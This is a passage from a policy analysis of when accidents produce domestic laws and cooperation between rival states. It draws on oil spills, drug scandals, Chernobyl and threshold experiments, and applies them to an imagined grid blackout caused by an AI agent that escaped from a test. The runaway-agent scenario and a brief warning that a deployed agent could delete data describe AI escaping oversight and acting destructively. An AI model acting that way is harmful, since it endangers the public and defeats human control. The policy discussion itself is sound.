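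| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | No deaths in the grounding; about 11 million gallons of oil | Liability bills that had been stuck since the 1970s | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths; more than 130 million gallons of oil | A regulator with broad powers, but no agreed bill | A reorganised regulator and new drilling rules | Weeks for the first steps, six years for the main rule on well control |
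| East Palestine, 2023 | No immediate deaths; a cleanup costing more than $2.2 billion | A bill with support from both parties, within a month | No rail safety law by October 2026 | More than three and a half years without one |

Elixir Sulfanilamide was a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of a drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how its maker dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. American law didn't require a safety test. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

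Congress had been close to replacing the old drug law before anyone died. By 1937, Ballentine writes, legislators had settled most of their arguments about the new bill, but it had stalled. The deaths revived the bill and led Congress to add a section requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. This is one of the clearest cases of learning, since the added section dealt directly with the cause of the deaths. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars of regulation commonly use a "tragedy narrative," in which something terrible happens, the public is outraged, and politicians act. That narrative is true of the 1938 law but leaves out the years of drafting.

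A drug scandal helped another pending bill in 1962. Thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, where regulators had not approved its sale. Congress responded with a law best known for requiring companies to prove that their drugs work. This was a useful reform but an odd response to a drug that had harmed babies. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on the bill since an investigation into drug prices, so the law owed as much to his earlier concerns as to thalidomide.

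The *Exxon Valdez* spill also ended a long deadlock. Congress had argued since the 1970s about who should pay for oil spills, and the two chambers disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. After the tanker ran aground in March 1989, television showed dying seabirds and otters for weeks. In June, ships spilled oil off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston within about a day. The following February, another tanker spilled oil onto beaches in southern California, so more legislators had oil on their own coasts. The final bill left the state laws in place, raised companies' liability and required new tankers to have double hulls. Both chambers passed it unanimously.

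Congress had less to do after Three Mile Island because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could already order changes at every reactor. The agency required better training and instruments, and plans to protect people within about ten miles of each plant. A regulator with existing powers can act quickly, but it is unlikely to replace its own leadership. The presidential commission on the accident recommended replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator, but President Carter and Congress kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more authority.

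The Deepwater Horizon spill killed 11 workers and released at least twelve times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*, but it did not lead to a comparable law. The House of Representatives narrowly passed a broad drilling bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it, and control of the House changed hands that November. Many Gulf coast politicians also wanted drilling to resume quickly because their states depended on it. The Interior Department split up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and inspected rigs. The department finished its main rule on well control in 2016 and loosened parts of it in 2019. Congress did agree in 2012 to send 80% of the water pollution penalties to the Gulf coast, which proved easier to pass than new duties for the industry.

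Of the five cases, East Palestine is the strongest evidence that having a bill ready is not enough to change the law. On 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing overheated on a freight train in this Ohio village and 38 cars derailed, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. Officials then burned off the chemicals in five tank cars, and news broadcasts across the country showed the huge black cloud. Ohio's two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a rail safety bill within a month. It cleared a Senate committee in May 2023, but Senator Maria Cantwell wrote in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee that it had been two votes short of the 60, out of 100, needed to overcome a filibuster.

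The bill came back in 2026 with support from President Trump and Vice President JD Vance, who had introduced the first version as a senator. It would require more safety checks and two crew members on each train, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. In May a House committee added it to a transport bill that Congress has to renew, according to *Three Years After East Palestine Train Derailment* (2026), from Chris Deluzio's office. Free-market groups organised against it, as Progressive Railroading reported in *Free market coalition authors letter against Railway Safety Act*. In October politicians in Washington had still "sat on their hands", according to the News and Sentinel's *Bipartisan rail safety bill must not be ignored* (2026). By then the cleanup had cost more than $2.2 billion, according to two former members of Congress in the Washington Examiner's *Trump is right to push Railway Safety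 Act* (2026).

Rail unions had wanted a two-person crew rule for years, but the derailed train already had three people on board, so the rule would not have prevented the accident. That doesn't make it a bad rule, but including it gave opponents a fair objection and made the whole bill harder to defend as a response to East Palestine.

Harm gives legislators a reason to act, but they still have to decide what to do, and the people who would lose from a new law can still oppose it. In 1938 and 1990, opposing sides had already spent years bargaining over a bill, and the accident made further delay embarrassing. In 2010 and 2023, much of that bargaining still had to happen while public attention was falling. Five well-known cases can't prove this explanation, and a bill that was nearly ready might have passed anyway. If so, the accident changed only when it passed and perhaps some of its contents.

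### What happens across many disasters

Famous cases also make change look more likely than it is, because people remember the disasters that changed something. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, avoided this problem by comparing 85 countries. Governments had scored their own progress under a United Nations agreement, from 1 to 5, on 22 tasks for reducing disaster risk in areas such as early warning and public education. The researchers calculated how much each country's average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015.

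The study then measured how bad 2007–2011 had been in each country, using a database of 10,976 natural hazard events since 1970. It compared the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses with the country's own long-term averages, so a flood season that was normal for Bangladesh would not count as a shock there. If disasters drive reform, countries that had an unusually bad few years should have improved more afterwards.

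The relationship between how far a country's losses exceeded their usual level and how much its score improved was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. The result changed little whether the researchers compared the bad years with the previous ten years or the previous forty, or whether they separated countries by income or type of hazard. About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but the hardest-hit countries were no more likely to be among them. Chile and Japan, for example, both suffered losses several times their usual level. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest increase in the study, while Japan's didn't change.

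The governments rated their own preparedness, so their scores could miss real reforms. A country that gave its evacuation plans a 4 might discover in a flood that they deserved a 2, improve them, and then honestly report a 4 again. The study also added together several years of events, so it can't rule out that an occasional huge disaster changes policy while the many smaller ones don't. It didn't cover local reforms either. Still, the study would have to have missed a great deal of reform for disasters to *usually* make governments better prepared.

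The result doesn't transfer directly to technological accidents. Japan's score for general disaster policy stayed the same after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. But in 2012, after the meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent one, which then wrote stricter standards that every reactor had to meet before restarting. The score would hardly reflect such a change. A government can't regulate a tsunami, but after a technological accident it can regulate the technology that failed, for example by banning tankers with single hulls.

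On the other hand, whatever failed in a technological accident usually has an owner with lawyers and lobbyists. Technological accidents may therefore produce both more sweeping laws and more determined resistance than natural disasters do. Nobody seems to have tested this on a sample of similar size. Until somebody does, forecasters should probably assume at first that an accident will not lead to a major law, then raise their estimate if a bill is already far advanced and its opponents are weak or divided.

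### Learning the wrong lesson

A new law may also respond to the wrong problem. In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), Birkland describes five common patterns after a disaster. He counts only one as learning, in which a careful investigation is followed by changes that fit its findings. His example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after which NASA began inspecting heat shields much more closely. In the other patterns, governments act before investigating, investigate for show, ignore the findings, or make changes unrelated to them.

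After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States changed its laws before it created a commission to investigate the attacks. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, within seven weeks. President Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security two days before he signed the one creating the commission.

The new department absorbed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states and cities cope with disasters. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), Birkland argues that the attacks gave little reason for this, because emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had performed fairly well under terrible conditions and the more obvious failures were in intelligence. The government moved FEMA's work on preparedness to another part of the department. It also gave local agencies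 money for equipment for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and wrote national plans with little help from the people who usually manage floods and storms. The main national plan was only months old when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

This reorganisation probably made the response to Katrina worse, but nobody can say by how much. Birkland points out that FEMA was already declining before September 2001, that New Orleans failed to carry out its own emergency plan, and that the storm might have overwhelmed even the stronger FEMA of the 1990s. Some other changes after the attacks were well suited to the threat. Reinforced cockpit doors, for example, made it much harder for hijackers to take over an airliner.

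Sometimes officials already know the lesson and have failed to act on it. After Katrina, the White House published lessons about planning, communications, evacuation and coordination. Donahue and Tuohy (2006) write in *Lessons We Don't Learn* that these surprised nobody in emergency response, because they already knew about the problems. Birkland calls the White House report a "fantasy learning document", his term for documents that give the appearance of learning.

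He adapted the phrase from the sociologist Lee Clarke. In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke calls a plan a fantasy document if it has little chance of working but reassures people that somebody is in control. One of his examples is the oil spill plans that were in place for Prince William Sound when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there. The pipeline company had promised to get equipment to a large spill within about five hours. But the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service and unloaded, and it took more than twice that long to arrive.

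The law that followed required oil companies to write response plans, and companies kept producing fantasy documents to meet it. BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which the regulator approved before the Deepwater Horizon spill, listed walruses among the animals that might need protection, although none live there. It also named a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier. Evidently nobody at BP or the regulator had read it as a plan they might have to use. A legal duty to have a plan achieves little unless somebody outside the company tests it, preferably without warning.

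Good reforms can also be reversed. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* describes Project Impact, which FEMA launched in 1997 to help communities reduce damage before disasters struck. Seattle was one of its most active participants. When an earthquake shook the region in February 2001, some politicians credited the programme with the relatively light damage, though the earthquake's depth probably helped too. The Bush administration ended the programme that year, saying it was ineffective. It was easy to end because an agency director had created it without a specific law, it was too new to have firm evidence of success, and few local officials fought for it. AI policy has already had a similar reversal. President Biden issued a broad executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

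### What voters reward

Politicians have good electoral reasons to prefer cleaning up after a disaster to preparing for one. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential votes in more than 3,000 US counties from 1988 to 2004 with each county's federal disaster spending. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points in that county. They estimated that each extra vote took about $27,000 of relief spending, and they detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending.

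Yet preparedness was a much better use of public money. Each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in the long run after allowing for interest and projects wearing out. The four-year figure could plausibly be anywhere from under $2 to about $13, but even the low end would justify the spending. The federal government nevertheless spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

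In the study, voters ignored preparedness even when a project began and ended within one president's term, so the problem wasn't only that the wrong president got the credit. Voters responded only to relief paid directly to people and businesses. They gave no detectable reward for money that helped a whole community, such as grants for clearing debris. This suggests that voters care more about a cheque than about relief in general.

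People may still want governments to prepare. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022), Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor report a national survey experiment in which the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Both results could be right, because a survey presents people with the choice, while voters see the relief cheque but not the flood that a culvert prevented. Politicians might win votes with preparedness if they made it more visible, though a survey can't show how many.

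### What could pass after the grid failure

The North American blackout of August 2003 is the nearest legal precedent for the grid failure. The main reliability standards for American utilities were then voluntary. Bills to make them binding had been in Congress since the late 1990s, and both much of the electricity industry and the official investigation supported the change. Congress still took two years to pass it, because it was part of a huge energy bill that legislators were fighting over for other reasons, including who should pay for groundwater pollution from a petrol additive. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave federal regulators the power to enforce the standards.

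That law would let American regulators respond to the grid failure without waiting for Congress. They could order new standards for what an AI agent may do in a utility's control systems and how staff must be able to disconnect it. By late 2026, Congress had not given any agency comparable authority over the safety of AI models, although several bills proposed it. Utilities would therefore probably face new rules before AI developers did, even if the agent's developer was more to blame. In the imagined case, the agent escaped from a test, so rules for utilities alone would not address how it got out.

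The main proposals differ in how ready they are and who would dispute them. The last column is a judgement based on the earlier accidents.

| Measure | How ready is it? | Likely supporters | Likely opponents | Prospects after the grid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation and money for grid defences | Needs little new drafting | Local politicians, utilities, sellers of defensive AI | Few | Very good, within months |
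| Limits on AI agents in grid controls | Regulators already have most of the powers | Grid engineers, consumer groups | Utilities that rely on automation, software suppliers | Good, within a year or two |
| Wider reporting of incidents and protected logs | Several models exist, including California's law and the OECD's criteria | Safety researchers, insurers, careful developers | Companies that fear lawsuits | Good |
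| Outside testing before release | Draft bills exist, but few qualified testers | Safety groups, some large developers | Developers that expect to fall behind, officials worried about China | Uncertain |
| Licences or limits on capability | Mostly outlines, with disputed thresholds | Campaigners for a slowdown | Much of the industry, many security officials | Poor, unless a second accident follows |

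Funding would be the easiest measure to pass, and it could be useful, since a better-defended grid would withstand attacks by people as well as by runaway AI agents. To keep politicians from passing only the funding, people who wanted stricter rules might do better to put both measures in the same bill. Opponents of the rules would then have to vote against the funding too.

AI safety advocates are in some ways better placed than the earthquake engineers. They have research organisations, campaign groups and sympathetic legislators, and some large developers have asked for federal oversight. Most Americans wanted slower AI development even before any disaster. The earthquake engineers largely agreed on what to build, but AI safety advocates disagree about whether to test models, license them or stop making more capable ones. After the blackout, they could easily spend the first month arguing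 with one another in front of the same committees.

Timing would also be a problem. A bill written in the first weeks could repeat the mistake of 2002 and fix something that hadn't failed, but if legislators waited for the full report, public attention could fade before they acted. They could instead pass measures that make sense whatever the cause, such as requirements to preserve logs and report incidents, and in the same law give a regulator the power to write more specific rules once the investigators have finished. The regulator would then have something like the authority that made reform after Three Mile Island so quick.

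Shutdown plans would need particular care because they could easily become fantasy documents. A developer might promise in writing to disable every copy of a runaway agent within an hour. An inspector could test this by releasing a harmless agent on an isolated network, without telling the company when, and timing how long its staff took to find all the copies. Such drills cost money and could embarrass the company, so a law requiring only a plan would probably pass more easily than one requiring drills.

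The chance of a major federal law within two years might be about even if a strong bill on AI developers had cleared a committee in each chamber before the blackout. It would be much lower if Congress had to start drafting after the power came back. A small group of senators could still block the bill, as happened after East Palestine, and its supporters might again have to attach it to a bill Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. That would improve its chances, though negotiators could remove the most disputed parts with little public notice.

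## When does an accident bring rival states to cooperate?

Neither American nor Chinese law would bind AI developers in the other country, so after an accident that crossed borders, some of the necessary steps would depend on governments that distrust each other. Rival states have occasionally reached agreements within months of a disaster. The quickest agreements usually required little, such as a promise to warn neighbouring countries. Limits on a dangerous technology have taken years to negotiate, and sometimes states never agreed on them.

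### Six famous cases

| Event | What states agreed | How fast | Institution already in place | Did the harm cross borders? | Did states agree on the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions, on warning other countries and on emergency help | 5 months | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Yes | On the source, yes; on why the reactor exploded, only later |
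| Fukushima, 2011 | A non-binding action plan | 6 months | IAEA | Hardly | Largely |
| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Montreal Protocol, with binding cuts in the chemicals responsible | 28 months | UN Environment Programme | Yes, worldwide | On the general theory, mostly; on the hole itself, not yet |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Financial Stability Board, then stricter standards for banks | 7 months, then 27 | Central banks, the G20, the Basel Committee | Yes | Well enough to act |
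| WannaCry, 2017 | No new treaty | None | None with authority over cyberattacks | Yes, about 100 countries in a day | No |
| COVID-19, 2020 | A pandemic agreement with few firm duties | More than 5 years | World Health Organization (WHO) | Yes, worldwide | No |

Soviet secrecy after Chernobyl gave other governments an obvious first demand, that countries be required to report nuclear accidents. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, governments adopted one convention on notifying other countries of an accident and another on requesting and offering help. The drafters could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had issued on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The Soviet Union already belonged to the agency and signed both conventions. Governments did not have to settle why the reactor had exploded before they adopted the conventions. The agency's experts at first mostly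 blamed the operators, and gave more weight to the reactor's design only in 1992.

States did not adopt a convention on how to build and run reactors until 1994, eight years after the accident. It relies mainly on governments reviewing one another's reports.

Fukushima was rated as severe as Chernobyl on the IAEA's scale, and the agency could still organise a response. But little harm reached other countries, and states already had a duty to warn each other of accidents. The remaining question was whether to require expensive upgrades to old plants. Switzerland proposed a binding rule, the United States and Russia opposed it, and in 2015 the member states adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

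The Montreal Protocol of 1987 imposed real costs. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments had signed a general convention two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years. Scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole when negotiators finished the protocol, so the hole may have helped more by creating a sense of urgency than by providing evidence.

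As Wilkinson and colleagues point out in their Chatham House paper, governments moved quickly in the 2008 financial crisis because all the major economies were in trouble at once and had central banks that knew how to act. They also credit a shared understanding of how losses spread from bank to bank. But that understanding had limits, and in 2011 the official American inquiry split into three rival accounts of the crisis. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

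In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, and a researcher slowed the attack by buying a web address that the program checked. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but very little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues think the attack helped clarify that hospitals are off limits, but UN experts had already written a norm against attacking critical infrastructure in 2015, and their next round of talks collapsed a month after WannaCry. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea, which denied it. The attackers had used a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, which left the accusers open to criticism too.

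COVID-19 did more damage than the other five events, and an international body already existed to deal with it. Scientists shared the virus's genome within weeks, and companies worked across borders to develop vaccines. But governments competed for vaccine doses and argued about where the virus came from. The pandemic agreement they adopted in May 2025 left the rules on sharing pathogens for later, and the United States stayed out.

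As with domestic laws, famous cases make agreement look more likely than it is. A fair test would include accidents that didn't lead to cooperation. In 1979, for example, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union and the United States both belonged to a treaty banning biological weapons, but it had no inspectors. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, US officials didn't believe them, and the accident deepened distrust until Russia's president admitted the truth in 1992. The six events compared here were hand-picked and differ in half a dozen ways, so they can't establish which difference mattered.

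These cases count against some simple theories. Huge harm and an existing institution were not enough to bring rival states to cooperate during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and agreement on the cause did not produce a binding treaty after Fukushima. The cost of an agreement explains more. Warning a neighbour costs a government almost nothing, while rebuilding its reactors costs billions. States accepted higher costs under the Montreal Protocol when substitutes were in sight and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it.

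### Why it matters where the danger begins

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps explain why states that all fear a catastrophe may still fail to prevent it. Suppose each of ten states loses 1 point for every unit of restraint it practises, such as a month's delay in releasing a risky model. If their total restraint is too low, a catastrophe occurs and every state loses 30 points.

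Suppose ten states know that 100 units will suffice, and each has promised 10. A state that drops its share saves 10 but loses 30, because the total falls to 90, which is too little. It therefore has no reason to cheat if it expects the other nine to contribute. But if it expects them to cheat, its own 10 units would be wasted, so the states need to talk beforehand and believe one another.

Now suppose the number of units of restraint needed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. One more unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 200. Since a catastrophe would cost each state 30, that reduction is worth 0.15 (30 ÷ 200) to each state and 1.5 to all ten together. The unit costs 1, so it benefits the group but leaves the state that pays for it worse off. Each state therefore provides none and loses 30, although they would all have been safe if each had paid 20.

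A little uncertainty does less damage to cooperation. An extra unit's value to the state that contributes it is 30 divided by the width of the range, so the state gains more than it gives up once the range is narrower than 30 units. If states knew that the required total lay between 90 and 110 units, an extra unit would be worth 1.5 to its contributor, and a promise of 11 units each could hold.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this reasoning on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost a much larger sum. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. For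 groups facing uncertainty, a spinning wheel on a screen determined the unknown numbers after everyone had bought their chips.

| Chips needed | Loss per student if the group fell short | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
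| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Two groups failed even though they knew the threshold, and in each, a single student had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, students proposed higher targets but bought about half as many chips, and roughly four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

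If states behave similarly, then to cooperate they need to agree on roughly where the danger from AI begins, but not on how bad a catastrophe would be. People who warn publicly about AI say much more about how bad a catastrophe would be than about where the danger begins.

They would need to agree quite precisely on where the threshold lies. Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in a second experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Four groups in ten succeeded when the threshold could be anywhere between 145 and 155 chips, and none did when it could be anywhere between 140 and 160.

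States would already have been competing for years when an accident happened, so a game with a warning partway through is a better comparison. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. Most groups knew only that they needed to collect somewhere between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of them learned that the range had narrowed. Three in ten groups reached $120, the middle of the range, without a warning, compared with four in ten after a vague warning ($84 to $156) and seven in ten after a precise one ($108 to $132). The precise warning clearly raised contributions, but with ten groups of each kind, the difference in how many reached $120 could be chance.

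In their follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, the same researchers told some groups halfway through that the threshold was probably around 150 tokens, not the 100 or so they had expected. Those groups contributed much more than groups that heard nothing, but even people who believe a late warning may have too little time left to reach the new threshold. A group that had collected 60 tokens by the time of the warning needed 90 more, and the rules allowed at most 100 in the remaining rounds.

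### Would an accident show where the danger begins?

The grid failure would be a single case, showing governments that an agent with certain abilities, safeguards and access to computers could escape and cut off the power. They would know that this kind of danger begins at that point or earlier, but not how much restraint would prevent something worse. Some officials would conclude that the world had already gone too far. Others would notice that engineers had contained the agent in a week and decide that the real danger was still a long way off.

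Governments would also have reasons to set a capability limit where it suited them. If the runaway agent was slightly more capable than China's best model, a limit just below the agent's level would mainly restrict American companies, and the US government would look for a different measure. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' own danger thresholds already differ substantially, and that others have no reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed one.

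States can get around this problem by choosing a limit that inspectors can check, even if nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. For instance, they could ban AI agents that can copy themselves to new computers from operating power grids. Breaking such a rule would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, so the treaty would need its own penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, as well as rules for oil tankers that became more worthwhile to follow as more countries adopted them. An AI treaty could restrict sales of advanced chips to countries outside it, but this would work only if members controlled something that outsiders needed and couldn't soon make themselves.

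The experiments differ from the rivalry over AI in several ways. The players were mostly students with equal resources, whereas two states, the United States and China, dominate the most advanced AI. Having fewer players makes restraint somewhat more worthwhile. If the total loss of 300 in the worked example fell on two states, one more unit of restraint would be worth 0.75 to the state that contributed it, which is still less than the state gives up but much closer to breaking even. But a player who shirks in these games only saves money, while a state that shirks on AI may also get ahead of its rival.

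### When an accident speeds up the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that kind of competition, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is also its probability of success, so a winner at 0.7 has a 70% chance of a working system and a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

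The model's most important ingredient is enmity. At zero, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A team that trims its precautions slightly is more likely to win, which matters more to it when enmity is high. It also runs a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. When nobody knows how skilled any team is, these two effects balance at

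precautions = *μ* ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

up to a maximum of 1. Here *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. At *μ* = 1, dropping all precautions gains a team as much as moving from the lowest skill to the highest.

With *μ* at 1 and two teams at full enmity, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. Knowing more about a rival can raise the risk. If two teams at full enmity can see exactly how skilled each of them is, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners, although one that is far ahead can be careful.

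An accident could change several of these numbers at once. Fighting a runaway agent together might reduce enmity between states, while accusing each other of launching the agent would increase it. The agent's logs would also reveal its developer's capabilities, but other countries need some of those logs to stop the agent. Engineers could reduce this problem by first sharing what helps to detect the agent, such as the addresses it contacts and the commands it sends, and withholding details of how the developer trained it.

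A spectacular accident could also make rival states want the technology more. An AI agent that cut off electricity in several countries would demonstrate an ability that many armed forces would like to have. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin put the Soviet bomb project on an emergency footing within weeks. The comparison is loose, because Hiroshima was a deliberate attack and Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, but it shows that a government can see a catastrophe mainly as evidence of a capability it lacks.

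The model assumes that teams know the danger from the start, so it doesn't cover what happens when an accident makes them take it more seriously. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* examines that case and finds that greater fear of disaster does little to slow the players if the winner of the race takes nearly everything. Greater fear can even speed them up when each believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's, because the worse a disaster would be, the more important it seems to keep the careless side from winning. The paper expects a warning shot to help only if it changes what the players stand to gain or lose, for example by making them liable for the harm they cause.

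*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves a state's interests. It argues that a race makes disasters more likely, and that an agreement with limited checks could reduce that risk and keep a rival from gaining a decisive lead. On this view, leading states have good reason to cooperate once they understand the danger. Deterrence could help by buying time for a solution.

Both arguments may be sound on their own assumptions. Governments would disagree about whether the winner would take everything and about which side is more careful. An accident could provide evidence on the second question. If an American company's agent caused the blackout, American officials would find it harder to argue that the world is safer when their country leads, but if a Chinese agent caused it, they would probably feel vindicated. So an accident may slow a country most when its own system is at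 fault and its government admits it.

### Can states prepare for a useful crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues start from the view that normal diplomacy on AI has stalled. The United States has little incentive to restrain its own industry by treaty, and China can't let outsiders inspect its companies' models. A crisis could break the deadlock because leaders have to decide quickly, the usual opponents of an agreement lose influence, and doing nothing becomes more damaging. They expect this to work best when the problem is undeniable, the major powers all suffer, people already trust the relevant experts, and an existing body can coordinate the response.

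Most of its proposals would get these things ready beforehand:

- Diplomats would draft treaties in separable parts, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable AI risks, so that governments could adopt whichever parts fitted the crisis.
- Public AI safety institutes would get formal powers and money to respond to emergencies, along with teams that could work across borders.
- Governments would set up private channels for leaders and for technical experts, and rehearse their use.
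- Developers would build ways to shut models down and would agree beforehand on what to tell governments.
- Several countries would investigate the cause together, so that no single accuser had to be believed.

The case for drafting agreements before a crisis is plausible, but the paper's main example does not quite fit. Governments had proposals for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, from 2009 and adopted an amendment in 2016. Having a draft saved time, but no sudden crisis prompted them to adopt the amendment. The guidelines that the IAEA published before Chernobyl are better evidence, because the accident led governments to turn them into law.

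On a more cautious reading of the same history, whether a crisis brings rival states to cooperate depends on how far they have already prepared and how well their interests already match. By that measure, states are poorly placed to cooperate after an AI accident today. Several explanations of an AI failure may be partly true at once, whereas radioactive dust led investigators straight to Chernobyl. No international body has both deep knowledge of advanced AI and the standing to bring rivals into negotiations. On this reading, rules are likely to develop from narrow responses to particular incidents, so governments should use small incidents to practise.

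The hopeful and cautious readings lead to much the same recommendations, and differ mainly on what a crisis would add. The six cases fit the cautious reading better. If urgency alone could weaken vetoes, COVID-19 should have weakened many of them, and the Montreal Protocol, the strongest treaty of the six, built on more than a decade of research and bargaining. The hopeful reading is right that timing matters, because a duty to report nuclear accidents had been available for years before Chernobyl, but governments had not made it binding.

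Some of the Chatham House proposals would also help allies more than rivals. The paper recommends starting rapid-response teams among countries that already share intelligence, which is realistic but leaves out China. China was also not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes that governments launched in 2024. Countries such as Singapore or Switzerland could host meetings on neutral ground, as the paper suggests, but Washington and Beijing would still have to send people with the authority to share information.

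### What Washington and Beijing have in place

The United States and China took a first step without waiting for a disaster. When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments. At earlier meetings in New York, officials had discussed giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

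This fits the pattern of states first making agreements that require little of them. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump and Xi also seemed to disagree about the danger. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has insisted that it develop under human control.

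A direct line between rival states helps only if both sides answer it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Sixty years later, after American pilots shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A line for AI accidents would need technical staff at both ends, a list of events that each side must report, and permission to share a company's data without weeks of legal review. The two states could check that it worked by regularly sending test messages about minor incidents.

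China also has emergency plans that such a message could fit into. According to Zhang and colleagues, the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. That September, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. China has long used these phases for floods and industrial accidents, so local officials are familiar with them.

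Chinese regulators can act quickly at home. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone could download, spread through Chinese companies and local governments. Central authorities soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or data.

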